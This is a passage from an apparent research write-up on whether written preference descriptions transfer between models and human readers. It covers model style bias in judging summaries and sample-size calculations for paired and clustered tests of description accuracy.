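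| Models only | The wording isn't a code private to one reader | Models share associations or a liking for machine-written style; people lack film knowledge or skim the text | Paraphrase; explanations of unfamiliar terms; better pay for careful reading |
| Models from the same family only | The family shares associations | The other readers lack skill, or already predict well without the text | Raw history and no description for the other readers |
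| No one | The original reader learned a private convention or the writer's habits | The new readers are inattentive or too weak, or the test is too small | Paraphrase for the original reader; a reminder; a few worked examples |

If a written preference description helps other models but not human readers, its machine-written style is a plausible explanation. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), models picked the best of several summaries, and all of them rarely picked the human-written one. Gemma and Mistral models had similar preferences even though one tended to choose the last summary it saw and the other the first. The study tested judgments of summary quality, not of people's tastes, but it shows that models from different companies can react to style in the same way.

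There is little evidence so far that descriptions transfer only within a model family. In the grid by Liu and colleagues, for instance, the results depended little on whether the writer and reader matched.

### How many judgments a test needs

Small experiments can make either success or failure look more certain than it is. LangPTune's human readers, for example, scored 58.9 per cent with the trained descriptions and 54.7 with the untrained ones. Suppose the true accuracies are exactly these, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If separate groups judge separate customers, the number of judgments needed for each kind of description is

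$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 2{,}160$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 per cent. The full experiment would need about 4,320 judgments.

Pairing means testing both descriptions on the same customer and the same two films. As in McNemar's test, only the cases where exactly one description succeeds then count. If $q$ is their share, the number of pairs is roughly

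$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, q}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| Cases where exactly one description succeeds | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 49% (as if the answers were unrelated) | 2,160 |
| 44% (LangPTune's human readers, approximately) | 1,940 |
| 20% | 880 |
| 10% | 440 |

Each pair still takes two judgments. In LangPTune, pairing reduced the number of judgments needed by only about 10 per cent, because a different person read each version and people's guesses varied widely. A model with fixed weights would probably give the same answer to both versions more often, and this could reduce the number of pairs needed by more than half. Giving one person both versions might help in the same way, but they would probably remember the films and their first answer. Researchers could instead have several people read each version and compare the averages.

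These figures assume that every pair or judgment is independent. Suppose instead that customers in separate groups each contribute 20 choices, and that the reader's successes on one customer's choices have a correlation of 0.05. The required number of judgments for each kind of description then grows by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$, from 2,160 to about 4,200. Adding more customers is therefore better than adding more choices from the same customers.

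Comparing two readers' gains requires even more judgments, because it involves four accuracies, one for each reader with and without the description. With independent groups and accuracies in the same range, detecting that a model gains 4.2 points more than people do would take about 4,300 judgments in each of the four conditions, or more than 17,000 in total. A test of whether people gain at all can be much smaller if the effect is large. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent would take about 385 judgments with the description and 385 without it.
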